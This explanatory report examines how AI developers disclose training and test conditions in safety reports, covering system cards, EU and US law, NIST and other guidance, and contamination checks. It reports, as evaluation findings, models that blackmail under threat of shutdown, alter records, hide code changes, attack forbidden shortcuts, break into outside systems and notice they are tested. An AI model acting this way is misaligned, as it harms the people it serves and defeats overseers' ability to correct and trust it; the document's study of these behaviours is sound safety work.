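# Disclosing training and test conditions in AI safety evaluation reports

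## What training and test conditions are, and why a safety result depends on them

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data, or from trial and reward, rather than from handwritten rules. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these models to predict text in a huge number of documents, then train them further on sample conversations and on tasks where a grader rewards good work. The result is a very large set of numbers that nobody can yet read as a list of rules. An engineer who wants to know how the system will respond to a request for help with a poison, or to a password prompt that blocks an assigned task, has to test it and count how often it responds in each way.

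Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines safety evaluations as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from tests of what a model can do. Published reports usually include both kinds of test. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means only that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. How well such a score holds outside those tests depends on what the developer trained the model on, how the testers ran the tests, and how much the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

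### What a model report contains and who reads it

Developers publish their results in a model report, which most of them call a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. Its introduction spends less than a page on training, giving the sources of the training data in general terms and the date at which the model's knowledge stops. Later chapters cover weapons and the automation of AI research, hacking, harmful requests, the model's conduct when it uses software tools, alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and its general ability. The alignment chapter also reviews the training data.

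OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much of the same ground and includes a change log. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates, once to correct health scores that came from misconfigured tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, opens with the same sequence of headings: safety overview, data and training, internal deployment. Google splits the material between a model card and a separate safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counted 14 pages in that model's card and 217 in the safety report, and still could not tell what many of the scores meant.

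The first readers of a safety report work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. Regulators are the next readers. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it answers to. Business customers, academic researchers, journalists and rival developers also read these reports. Most of these readers cannot see the training data or rerun the company's private tests, so they have to rely almost entirely on the report.

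### The terms

*Training conditions* are the data, tasks, environments and reward signals a developer uses to train a system, including any that resemble the tests. At the time of Claude 4, for example, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat without tools. When testers gave the model tools and threatened it with shutdown in a fictional scenario, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to how little of that training involved tools.

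*Test conditions* are everything that testers fix or choose when they run a test: the version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the scoring. Small choices can change a result a great deal without making it wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI published the results. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for Astra noted that the model's scores were the maximum at any effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the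 system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

A *scenario family* is a group of test or training situations that share a structure, such as all tasks in which a model can hide a mistake from its user. The boundary between families is partly a matter of judgement, but an experiment in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides a useful series of increasingly different tests. The researchers trained a model to respect limits on what it was authorised to do, then tested it on fresh instances of the same task, on versions with different names, documents and tool commands, on new wordings of the permission, and finally on tasks that worked by a different mechanism. Safety carried over to the new names and wordings, but those changes leave the underlying structure alone, so a developer who stops there has tested only one family. Such testing can miss unsafe behaviour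 in other families. After Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, its researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found AI agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

A *held-out test* uses items that the developer kept out of training. In one of Astra's tests against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used as training data. Held-out items can still be very similar to training items. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a grid world where an agent has to find a goal. Earlier researchers placed goals at random across the map and kept the test goals out of training, but an agent can succeed there by interpolating between goals it has already met. The new experiment put the training obstacles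 and goals mostly near the centre and the test ones mostly near the edge. A test obstacle falls on cell $(i,j)$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha d((i,j),c)}$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre $c$ and $\alpha$ is positive. As $\alpha$ grows, the overlap between the training and test distributions shrinks towards zero, so the experimenters can choose how far from training they test. Testers of language models have no agreed measure of this distance and have to describe it in words.

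*Train-test overlap*, which many researchers call contamination, is the extent to which a system's training data includes the data used to test it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the research group Transluce found Claude 3.5 "solving" broken hacking exercises with memorised and made-up answers. It also notes that GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of coding problems from before 2021 and none of a more recent set, after OpenAI had claimed no contamination. Most ways of measuring overlap require access to the training data. Even when overlap is low, the test may resemble the training data, because a developer can remove every test item and still train on thousands of items from the same scenario family.

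A *generalisation claim* is a claim that behaviour seen in tests will also hold in situations the system was not trained on. OpenAI makes one when it calls Astra's improvement against multi-turn attackers "promising evidence of robustness generalization". Its reason is that those attackers were held out of training and were quite different from the ones used in it.

### An invented example

In an example with invented developers and figures, Developer A reports that its model behaved harmfully in 1% of test runs, and Developer B reports 4%. Both tested honestly, with the same prompts and scoring, on items that neither had used in training. But A drew all its test items from scenario families it had used in training, while B drew half of its items from families that were new to its model. An outside laboratory later tests each model on items from both familiar and new families.

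| | Headline figure | Families used in training | Families not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Developer B | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A's model fails three times as often as B's in new situations, but a reader of the headlines would think it was four times as safe.

Which model a customer should prefer depends on how much of the customer's use is new. If a share $u$ of that use falls in families outside A's training, A's overall failure rate is

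$$1\% \times (1-u) + 12\% \times u = (1 + 11u)\%.$$

A's failure rate equals B's 4% when $u = 3/11$, or about 27%. A is the better choice for a firm that wants the model for one narrow job of a kind covered in A's training. For a general assistant with half its use outside the families A trained on, A's rate is 6.5%, so B is the better choice. This calculation treats all failures as equally serious and assumes that the laboratory's new families resemble those users will bring. Readers can't do it from the headline figures. A's report would have to list the training families and give separate results for families inside and outside that list, much as 3GPP, the standards body for mobile phones, has companies report results by how the test conditions relate to the training conditions.

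Two versions of a model can score alike on one safety test and differ on another because they were trained on different data. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests that offered it an unethical shortcut. They then trained it on thousands of similar scenarios in which an assistant declined the shortcut, and the rate fell only to 15%. With better-written responses, in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of them to about 1%. Yet training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. A much smaller and quite different training set, in which users with an ethical problem ask the assistant for advice, brought the same improvement on the original tests and better results on the audit.

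The same researchers also report a comparison of two released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the lookalike scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in scenarios very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the Sonnet 4 experiment, which started from the same model each time, because the two released models differ in other ways.

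A dispute over Astra shows how much an outside reader's verdict can depend on knowing the training and test conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with very hard hacking problems and a planted, forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objected that the gains were largest on tests resembling the July incident and smaller in broader settings, which would fit a developer fixing problems one at a time. The post overstates this contrast, since harmful outcomes also fell from 18.8% to 3.4% in OpenAI's simulated workplaces when the model lacked the instructions that normally tell it when to ask for approval. Still, the suspicion was reasonable,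 and test scores alone could not show whether it was correct.

On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to clarify how the tests related to training. It had not built any training environments to target the shortcut test, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It built two of its other tests after training ended. In one of them, the model meets a barrier such as an access error, and the rate at which it tried to get round the barrier fell from 64% to 19%. This drop is better evidence of generalisation than the zero on the shortcut test because the model could not have been trained on the later test, although its training may have included similar situations.

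### Repeating, interpreting and comparing a result

A developer may disclose its training and test conditions so that others can repeat a test, interpret the result, or compare it with someone else's, and each of these purposes requires different information.

To repeat a test, another team needs the exact test conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the settings and the scoring, and to keep full logs. None of these records describes how the model was trained, so a second laboratory could repeat developer A's test exactly and get 1% again without learning anything about the 12%.

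To work out what a result implies for real use, a reader needs to know how the test items relate to the model's training and to the way people will use it, but not the version number of the test code. The reader also needs to know whether the model recognised that it was being tested, since it may then have behaved differently. The evaluation firm Apollo Research found that, in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Given that rate and only three days of testing, Apollo told OpenAI that the low counts of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

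Comparing models requires the most disclosure. Any condition that differs between two models' tests and could have affected the scores is a possible explanation for the gap between them, so a reader needs the training and test conditions of both models, described in matching terms. The scoring method alone can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI reports 58.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 55.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol before adjusting for answer length, and 56.5 and 57.0 after. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants scoring to be identical whenever evaluators compare models. It lets developers use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do, but each developer has to show how much effort it put into finding good ones.

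An outside laboratory that tests both models with the same set-up removes most of the differences in test conditions, but not the differences in training. If the laboratory in the invented example had used only scenario families familiar to A, it would have ranked A first again, even though it tested both models under identical conditions.

Safety results in current model reports are hard to compare. OpenAI warns that scores from its own earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Different companies may also use the word "safeguards" to mean different things. Anthropic tests its final model with "safeguards" unless it states otherwise, and contrasts this with a "helpful-only" version that has none. OpenAI ran its main benchmark of harmful requests without "system-level safeguards", meaning protections outside the model,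 such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A reader comparing the two refusal rates cannot tell from those words alone whether both companies tested with the same protections switched on.

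## What current laws and guidelines ask a report to state

Whether a company has to say which safeguards were running during a test depends on where it offers the model, how powerful the model is and what the company has promised. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on safety reporting for the most capable models. Standards agencies, government institutes and researchers have published much more detailed guidance, which is not binding. Under any of these texts, someone writing a report has to decide what to state about training and test conditions, and whether to explain how similar the tests were to the training.

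### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it is based. The duties for such models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

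Article 53 requires technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". An annex sets out the minimum contents. The developer has to describe its training methods, its main design choices, what it designed the model to optimise, and the type, origin, amount and selection of the data used for training, testing and validation. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, also have to describe their evaluation strategies, including the criteria, metrics and results. They have to describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and any fine-tuning for alignment.

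The annex covers both training data and test data but has no entry for comparing them. A developer could describe both accurately and still leave an official to work out how many test scenarios had counterparts in training. The public would not see the full documentation, which goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they request it.

The developer publishes a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. The summary is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so it concentrates on where the data came from. A list of sources is of limited use to a reader of safety results because it does not show how the developer wrote its training examples, which made a large difference in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment.

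The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about tests. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show the Commission that they meet their duties under the Act, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk.

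Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office a Model Report when it releases such a model. The report describes in general terms how the company developed the model, including its training method and data, and how this differs from the company's other models. It also explains how the company ran and scored its evaluations and how it drew out the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Random sampling stops a company from picking the transcripts that make its model look best. Outsiders may never see any of this, because the Code calls for a published summary only where one would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

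Appendix 3 of the chapter comes closest to addressing the relation between training and test conditions. It requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. A result has internal validity if it reflects what the model did in the test rather than a flaw in the method. That would exclude simple overlap between training and test data, since a model that has memorised the answers is not showing the ability the test was meant to measure. External validity is the extent to which results hold in real-world conditions.

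These requirements would not necessarily expose Developer A in the invented example, whose model failed in 1% of runs on familiar scenario families and 12% on unfamiliar ones. The 1% figure is reproducible, and the method was sound. Its weakness is external validity, and only because customers bring tasks from outside A's training. An official could reasonably ask for the 12% figure under that heading. But external validity concerns how well the tests represent real use, and A could write several honest pages about that without mentioning which families it had trained on.

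### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who use more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Much of what a system card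 covers, such as ordinary harmful requests or bad health advice, falls outside this definition.

The statute's list does not mention prompts, tools, numbers of attempts, scoring, training data or training tasks. A large developer could probably satisfy it with a few paragraphs saying that it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, that it found the risk acceptable, and that one outside laboratory took part. Model reports from the leading companies already contain far more.

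Two other provisions, both in SB 53, may have more effect on what a careful writer discloses. The first forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew its model behaved well only in situations resembling its training, but presented the results as evidence about all situations, might have to defend that claim to the attorney general. The second requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and penalises them for breaking it. A voluntary guideline can therefore gain legal force if a developer commits to it in definite terms in its framework.

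New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so a report that complies with that law should need few changes to how it describes the tests. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare the test scenarios with the training tasks, which outside readers can't do, but the auditor would need to know that this comparison is worth making.

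### NIST's drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is writing voluntary guidance with the kind of detail that the state laws lack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft numbered AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network was still citing the initial draft in July.

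The NIST draft covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software or another model scores. Separate sections cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at outside evaluators and at organisations that develop or deploy AI.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives some details of the agency's draft. The draft asks evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. It describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. It also warns that the prompt format and other features of the task environment can affect results in ways the statistical analysis does not account for. Another practice in the draft covers reporting qualified claims, which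 are claims stated with their limits.

The Princeton researchers supported these practices and asked NIST to recommend that reports also give the variation between repeated runs and show how scores change when testers reword the instructions, reorder the data or simulate a network fault. They had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that an agent often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Two models could therefore have equal average scores even if only one failed on the same tasks each time, which would let its owner fix or avoid them. A trivial rewording of the instructions could also make an agent fail.

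All these additions concern test conditions. A model could pass every reworded version of a task because its developer had trained it on that kind of task, and the report would show it as reliable. For this reason, *Shortcuts and Boundaries* had to go on to test tasks with a different mechanism.

NIST has since begun work on a second kind of test, which measures uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a draft, SP 2400-801, for comments through 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the agency has recently adopted. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the NIST centre behind these drafts is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Older documents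 call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, so a search for the current guidance should include both names.

### The International Network and its Canadian member

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its voluntary best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026, building on NIST's draft. NIST (2026) also reported that the preliminary consensus at a meeting of Network members in December 2025 reflected much of the American centre's own work. The two texts agree on most points, but their agreement is weak evidence that these are the right things to disclose, because the texts share so much of their origin.

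The Network wants evaluators to report how much reasoning effort they allowed the model, in addition to basic records of versions, prompts and scoring. It also wants them to justify settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Evaluators should state whether safeguards were on or off and why. If the model wrote that it might be in a test, they should report that next to the results and discuss how it may have affected them. An evaluator who followed this advice and named each safeguard would remove the ambiguity that makes Anthropic's and OpenAI's refusal rates hard to compare.

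However, the document does not apply to most of what a reader would consider safety tests. It covers automated tests, largely of capability, that use existing benchmarks. It excludes attempts to break safeguards (including automated refusal tests), propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and uplift studies with human subjects. For AI agents, it mostly refers evaluators to other documents. It does not cover Anthropic's blackmail scenarios or OpenAI's test with a forbidden shortcut. It also does not cover the interpretation of results, so it gives evaluators little help in deciding how broad a claim to make.

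The document advises evaluators to consider contamination when they select a benchmark, because a model that was exposed to a benchmark's contents or formats in training can score higher than it would on fresh material. Including formats widens the usual idea of contamination considerably. A model can learn a test's format from training scenarios that contain none of the test's items, as happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on lookalike scenarios. The document's remedy is to keep the questions or answers private, which protects the contents but does little about the format. This passage also does not ask evaluators to publish their conclusions about the risk.

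The Network is much stricter about a separation that evaluators can enforce themselves. They should use one set of items while adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, and keep another set unseen for the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The same reasoning applies to a developer that keeps adjusting a model's training until a safety test improves. The final score then partly measures how well the developer fitted the model to that test. An outside evaluator cannot impose a separation in this case, because the developer controls the training and often also runs the tests.

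ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, has published a post about reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Its advice is voluntary, like the Network's, but broader, since it addresses developers as well as outside evaluators and is not limited to automated tests. ISED recommends that a report state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform, the method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also asks for the date when the evaluators created their test data, which helps a reader judge whether a model could have seen the items in training.

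ISED recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. According to the post, this is the range to expect on a different set of similar questions. The interval does not cover dissimilar questions, which matters a great deal for safety results. If Developer A had found harmful behaviour in 10 of 1,000 independent test runs, the usual calculation would give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The 12% failure rate on unfamiliar families is far outside that interval, and more runs on familiar families would not bring it inside. A writer who gives only the interval may make a narrow result look more general than it is.

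To deal with contamination, ISED recommends that evaluators hold back part of every benchmark, probably a large part, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training data. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. A much higher score on the public part suggests that the model has trained on it. ISED assumes that evaluators will have to detect contamination from outside, and does not ask developers to say what they trained on.

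Scale AI, which supplies data and tests, took a similar approach with DualChem, the benchmark in FedScoop's report. It has 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale withheld the data from developers so that the government could trust the results. This should prevent memorisation, but the general design is public, so a developer could still train on its own ambiguous chemistry questions.

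### Reporting templates from researchers

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most complete checklist for a single kind of test. They wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM is voluntary and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can use it as a template, and outsiders can use it to grade published reports. Later studies have graded reports this way, with mixed results for the developers. The criteria fall into six groups.

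| Group | What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the scores that would establish or exclude it, and a sample item | To see whether the test bears on the danger |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of items, how the grading rules arose, who or what graded, and checks on the graders | To judge whether the score is accurate |
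| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safety measures, and techniques for bringing out the model's ability | To judge whether a low score means low ability |
| Performance | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | To see how stable the score is |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another point of comparison | To know what counts as a high score |
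| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would overturn it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements | To follow the step from scores to decision |

The elicitation group matters most when a company uses a low score to argue that a model is safe to release. A model may score badly because it lacks the knowledge or because its refusal training stops it from answering. In the second case, someone who gets around the refusals can still obtain the knowledge. The interpretation group is unusual because it covers the company's decision as well as the test. A developer has to say in advance what result would have changed its decision, or state that it did not do so. It also has to report how long its staff had to study the results before release. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body and include that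 body's statement in the report.

The STREAM checklist has no item on what the developer trained the model on or whether the test items resemble the training data. McCaslin and colleagues also state that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a poor test can get a good grade if the developer describes it fully.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a much shorter card. They argue that system cards are too long for most readers and that evaluation details are scattered across too many places. Their card would appear wherever people find the model, such as a download page or a developer's dashboard. It lists the input types, output types and languages the developer tested, then gives a row for each capability or safety benchmark with the metric, the score for a plain prompt and the score for any other prompting method.

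Dhar and colleagues deliberately leave out training data, which they accept may be too sensitive or impractical for companies to disclose. They regard evaluation results as the most reliable basis for deciding whether to use a model. Their example card, for the openly available model OLMo 2, has a single row for safety, with a score of 80.6 on a suite that combines six datasets. A reader can't tell from the card which of the six the model did badly on, or whether its developer had trained it on similar prompts. If evaluation results depend on training as heavily as those of Kutasov and colleagues do, they are a less reliable basis for a decision without information about training.

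AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations. It sets minimum terms of access, independence and transparency for an organisation that tests another company's model. These terms affect how far readers should rely on a result. For example, a reader who did not know how little time Apollo Research had with Astra might give Apollo's findings too much weight. AEF-1 therefore complements a checklist such as STREAM, which focuses on the test itself.

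### Where the gap lies

For the most part, the voluntary guidelines cover test conditions well but barely address how tests relate to training. A writer who followed both the Network's document and STREAM would describe almost every choice in a capability test that could have affected the score, but would have to disclose almost nothing about training.

EU law requires developers to disclose a good deal about training, but mostly to officials. California's statute requires little disclosure about either training or testing. American model reports do include some detail about testing, but more because of developers' own habits and outside pressure than because of the law's wording.

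Several of the texts discuss how a test relates to the model's training, nearly always as contamination. They describe it as a hazard that evaluators should reduce by choosing new test items or keeping them secret. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers report train-test overlap themselves, but none of the guidelines here makes this a standard part of a report. The proposal also would not cover training on different items from the same scenario family as the test.

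Most of the tests the guidelines cover measure capability, which helps explain the neglect. In a test of dangerous capability, contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a virology benchmark will seem to know more virology than it does. The company may then take unnecessary precautions, which is wasteful but safe. In a test of behaviour, however, training on similar scenarios makes the model look better behaved than it will be elsewhere, and the company may release it with too few precautions. The guidance on disclosing how a test relates to training is therefore thinnest for behavioural tests, where omitting this information is most dangerous. The Network's document excludes behavioural tests altogether.

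The table lists what each instrument requires or recommends. It omits NIST's new draft on uplift, as well as AEF-1 and the Illinois law, whose main contributions are terms of access and audits.

| Instrument | Force and status in late 2026 | Training conditions | Test conditions | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Methods, design choices and data, for officials; summary of content for the public | Evaluation strategies, metrics and results, for models with systemic risk | No separate entry |
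| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign; signatories can use it to show compliance | General description of method and data | Set-up, scoring, elicitation and random samples | Indirect, through internal and external validity |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Binding; in force since January 2026 and from January 2027 | None | Summary of risk assessments and results | None |
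| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; draft of January 2026 | No section on it | Detailed, for automated benchmarks | Indirect, through qualified claims |
| International Network | Voluntary; July 2026 | None | Detailed, for automated capability tests | Advice to consider contamination when choosing a benchmark |
| ISED | Voluntary | None | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and limits | Advice to hold back test items |
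| STREAM | Voluntary; version 1, 2025 | None | Very detailed, for chemical and biological benchmarks | None |
| EvalCards | Voluntary; 2025 proposal | Left to other documents | Benchmark, metric and prompting method | None |

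## Describing the training conditions

A developer can describe its training conditions without publishing its training data. The writer should state the training data's cutoff date, whether the data contained the test items or close paraphrases of them, which scenario families the safety training shared with the tests, and whether the tested version is the released one. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a grader rewards good work in simulated environments, such as a mock office or a code repository. The writer should state which of these environments resembled the tests and whether the reward process had access to the model's written reasoning. Most of these facts take a sentence or two to report, but someone has to measure the overlap with the test items.

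### The data cut-off

The cut-off is the date of the newest material in the training data. Anthropic gives May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. Readers need this date to work out which public tests the model could have been trained on. A benchmark from March 2026 might be in either model's data, while one from August should be in neither. A model with a recent cut-off may also have been trained on news stories about well-known safety tests, such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, and could recognise a similar situation.

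The writer should give a date for each stage of training, because one date may not be enough. A developer might stop collecting web pages in June but keep writing safety scenarios until August, and those scenarios could borrow from a test that came out in July. Zhang and colleagues point out that public reports often don't make clear which data belongs to which stage, and that companies may not keep good track of this themselves.

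### Test items in the training data

Test items can get into the training data without anyone intending it. Evaluators post benchmarks on public websites, where developers collect text. Many benchmarks reuse older material, such as Wikipedia articles, that developers train on anyway. When an outsider tests a model over the internet, the developer may store the questions and train its next model on them.

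Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 200 of them were in the training data. The model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the rest. Its headline score is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.9 + 800 \times 0.6}{1000} = \frac{180 + 480}{1000} = 66\%,$$

while its clean score, on the items it had not seen, is 60%. In general, if a share $s$ of the items overlaps and the model scores $a$ on those and $c$ on the others, the headline exceeds the clean score by $s(a - c)$, here $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6 points. A reader therefore needs both scores as well as the share. If half the items overlapped but the model did only 2 points better on them, the headline would be just 1 point too high.

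The clean score can differ from what the model would have scored without the leak, because the 200 leaked items may be older and easier than the rest. If the model would have got 75% of them right anyway, its score without any leak would have been 63%. A developer can check for this by comparing the scores on the two groups of items for a model that trained on neither.

The same arithmetic applies to a test of behaviour. Suppose a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests that were in its training data and 10% of new ones. If 200 of the 1,000 test requests were in the training data, it complies with 2 of those and 80 of the other 800, so the report gives a failure rate of 8.2% when the rate on new requests is 10%.

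### Matching word sequences

A developer with access to the training data can look for the test items in it directly. The usual method has five steps:

1. Remove punctuation and other differences of format from both the test items and the training data.
2. Cut each test item into every possible run of $n$ consecutive tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. These runs are called n-grams. An item of 100 tokens contains 93 runs of 8.
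3. Search the training data for each run.
4. Flag an item as overlapping if enough of its runs turn up.
5. Score the model again without the flagged items, and report both scores.

Developers differ on nearly every step. The first three rows of the table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | What the developer looked for | What counted as overlap | What the developer did next |
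|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Three random strings of 50 characters from each test item | Any one of them in the training data | Discarded the item and rescored |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Runs of 8 tokens | A minimum share of the item's tokens in matching runs, set separately for each benchmark | Compared the clean items with the full set |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | Runs of 13 tokens | Any match | Discarded the item and rescored |
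| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), longer test items | Runs of 20 tokens | More than 40% of runs shared with a test | Removed the training document |

The method a developer uses to detect test items in its training data affects the result. If half the text of a long item was in the training data, OpenAI's check, which searches for three random strings from the item, would miss it roughly one time in eight. For multiple-choice tests, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs, so a web page with four could stay in. Two developers can both report 5% overlap and mean quite different things, so reports have to give the method along with the figure.

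Word matching also produces false alarms. Questions in the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, often share a 14-word opening, so a rule that flags any 13 matching words in a row may flag a new question. Zhang and colleagues note that even these matches are informative, because they suggest that the model was trained on LSAT questions or something similar.

Missed overlap is the bigger problem, because a translation, summary or paraphrase can give away the answer without sharing a long run of words with the original. Anthropic found an example in questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5 made a small mistake and arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have been 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic then found that the training data contained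 rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models, although it had filtered the data specifically to remove such material.

Checks that look for shared wording between training and test data are especially likely to miss overlap in safety tests. A training scenario about a hospital scheduler that learns it will be replaced may share no run of eight words with a test scenario about an email assistant in the same position. Some newer methods compare meaning instead, by asking a language model whether two texts match or by converting each text to a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. For behavioural tests, a developer should use one of these methods and have people check a sample of the matches.

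### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it, as Anthropic does for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Outsiders can also check whether a model can reproduce the string. If it can, it has probably trained on a document from the benchmark.

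This takes little effort, but it depends on the canary string staying with the items. Someone who copies a question to a forum rarely copies the canary, and anyone can delete it. The benchmark's source articles or exams never contained it. A model may also know the string only because people have quoted it in discussions of contamination, which would make the benchmark look leaked when it was not. After its trouble with AIME, Anthropic asked people who publish models' answers to benchmark questions to attach canaries to the answers too. Testers who publish transcripts of safety scenarios could do the same.

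### Testing for overlap without the data

Outsiders can sometimes detect overlap from the model alone. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, relied on the fact that the order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary. A model that has trained on the file may have memorised that order and so assign it a higher probability than other orders, which would not be expected of a model that has never seen the file.

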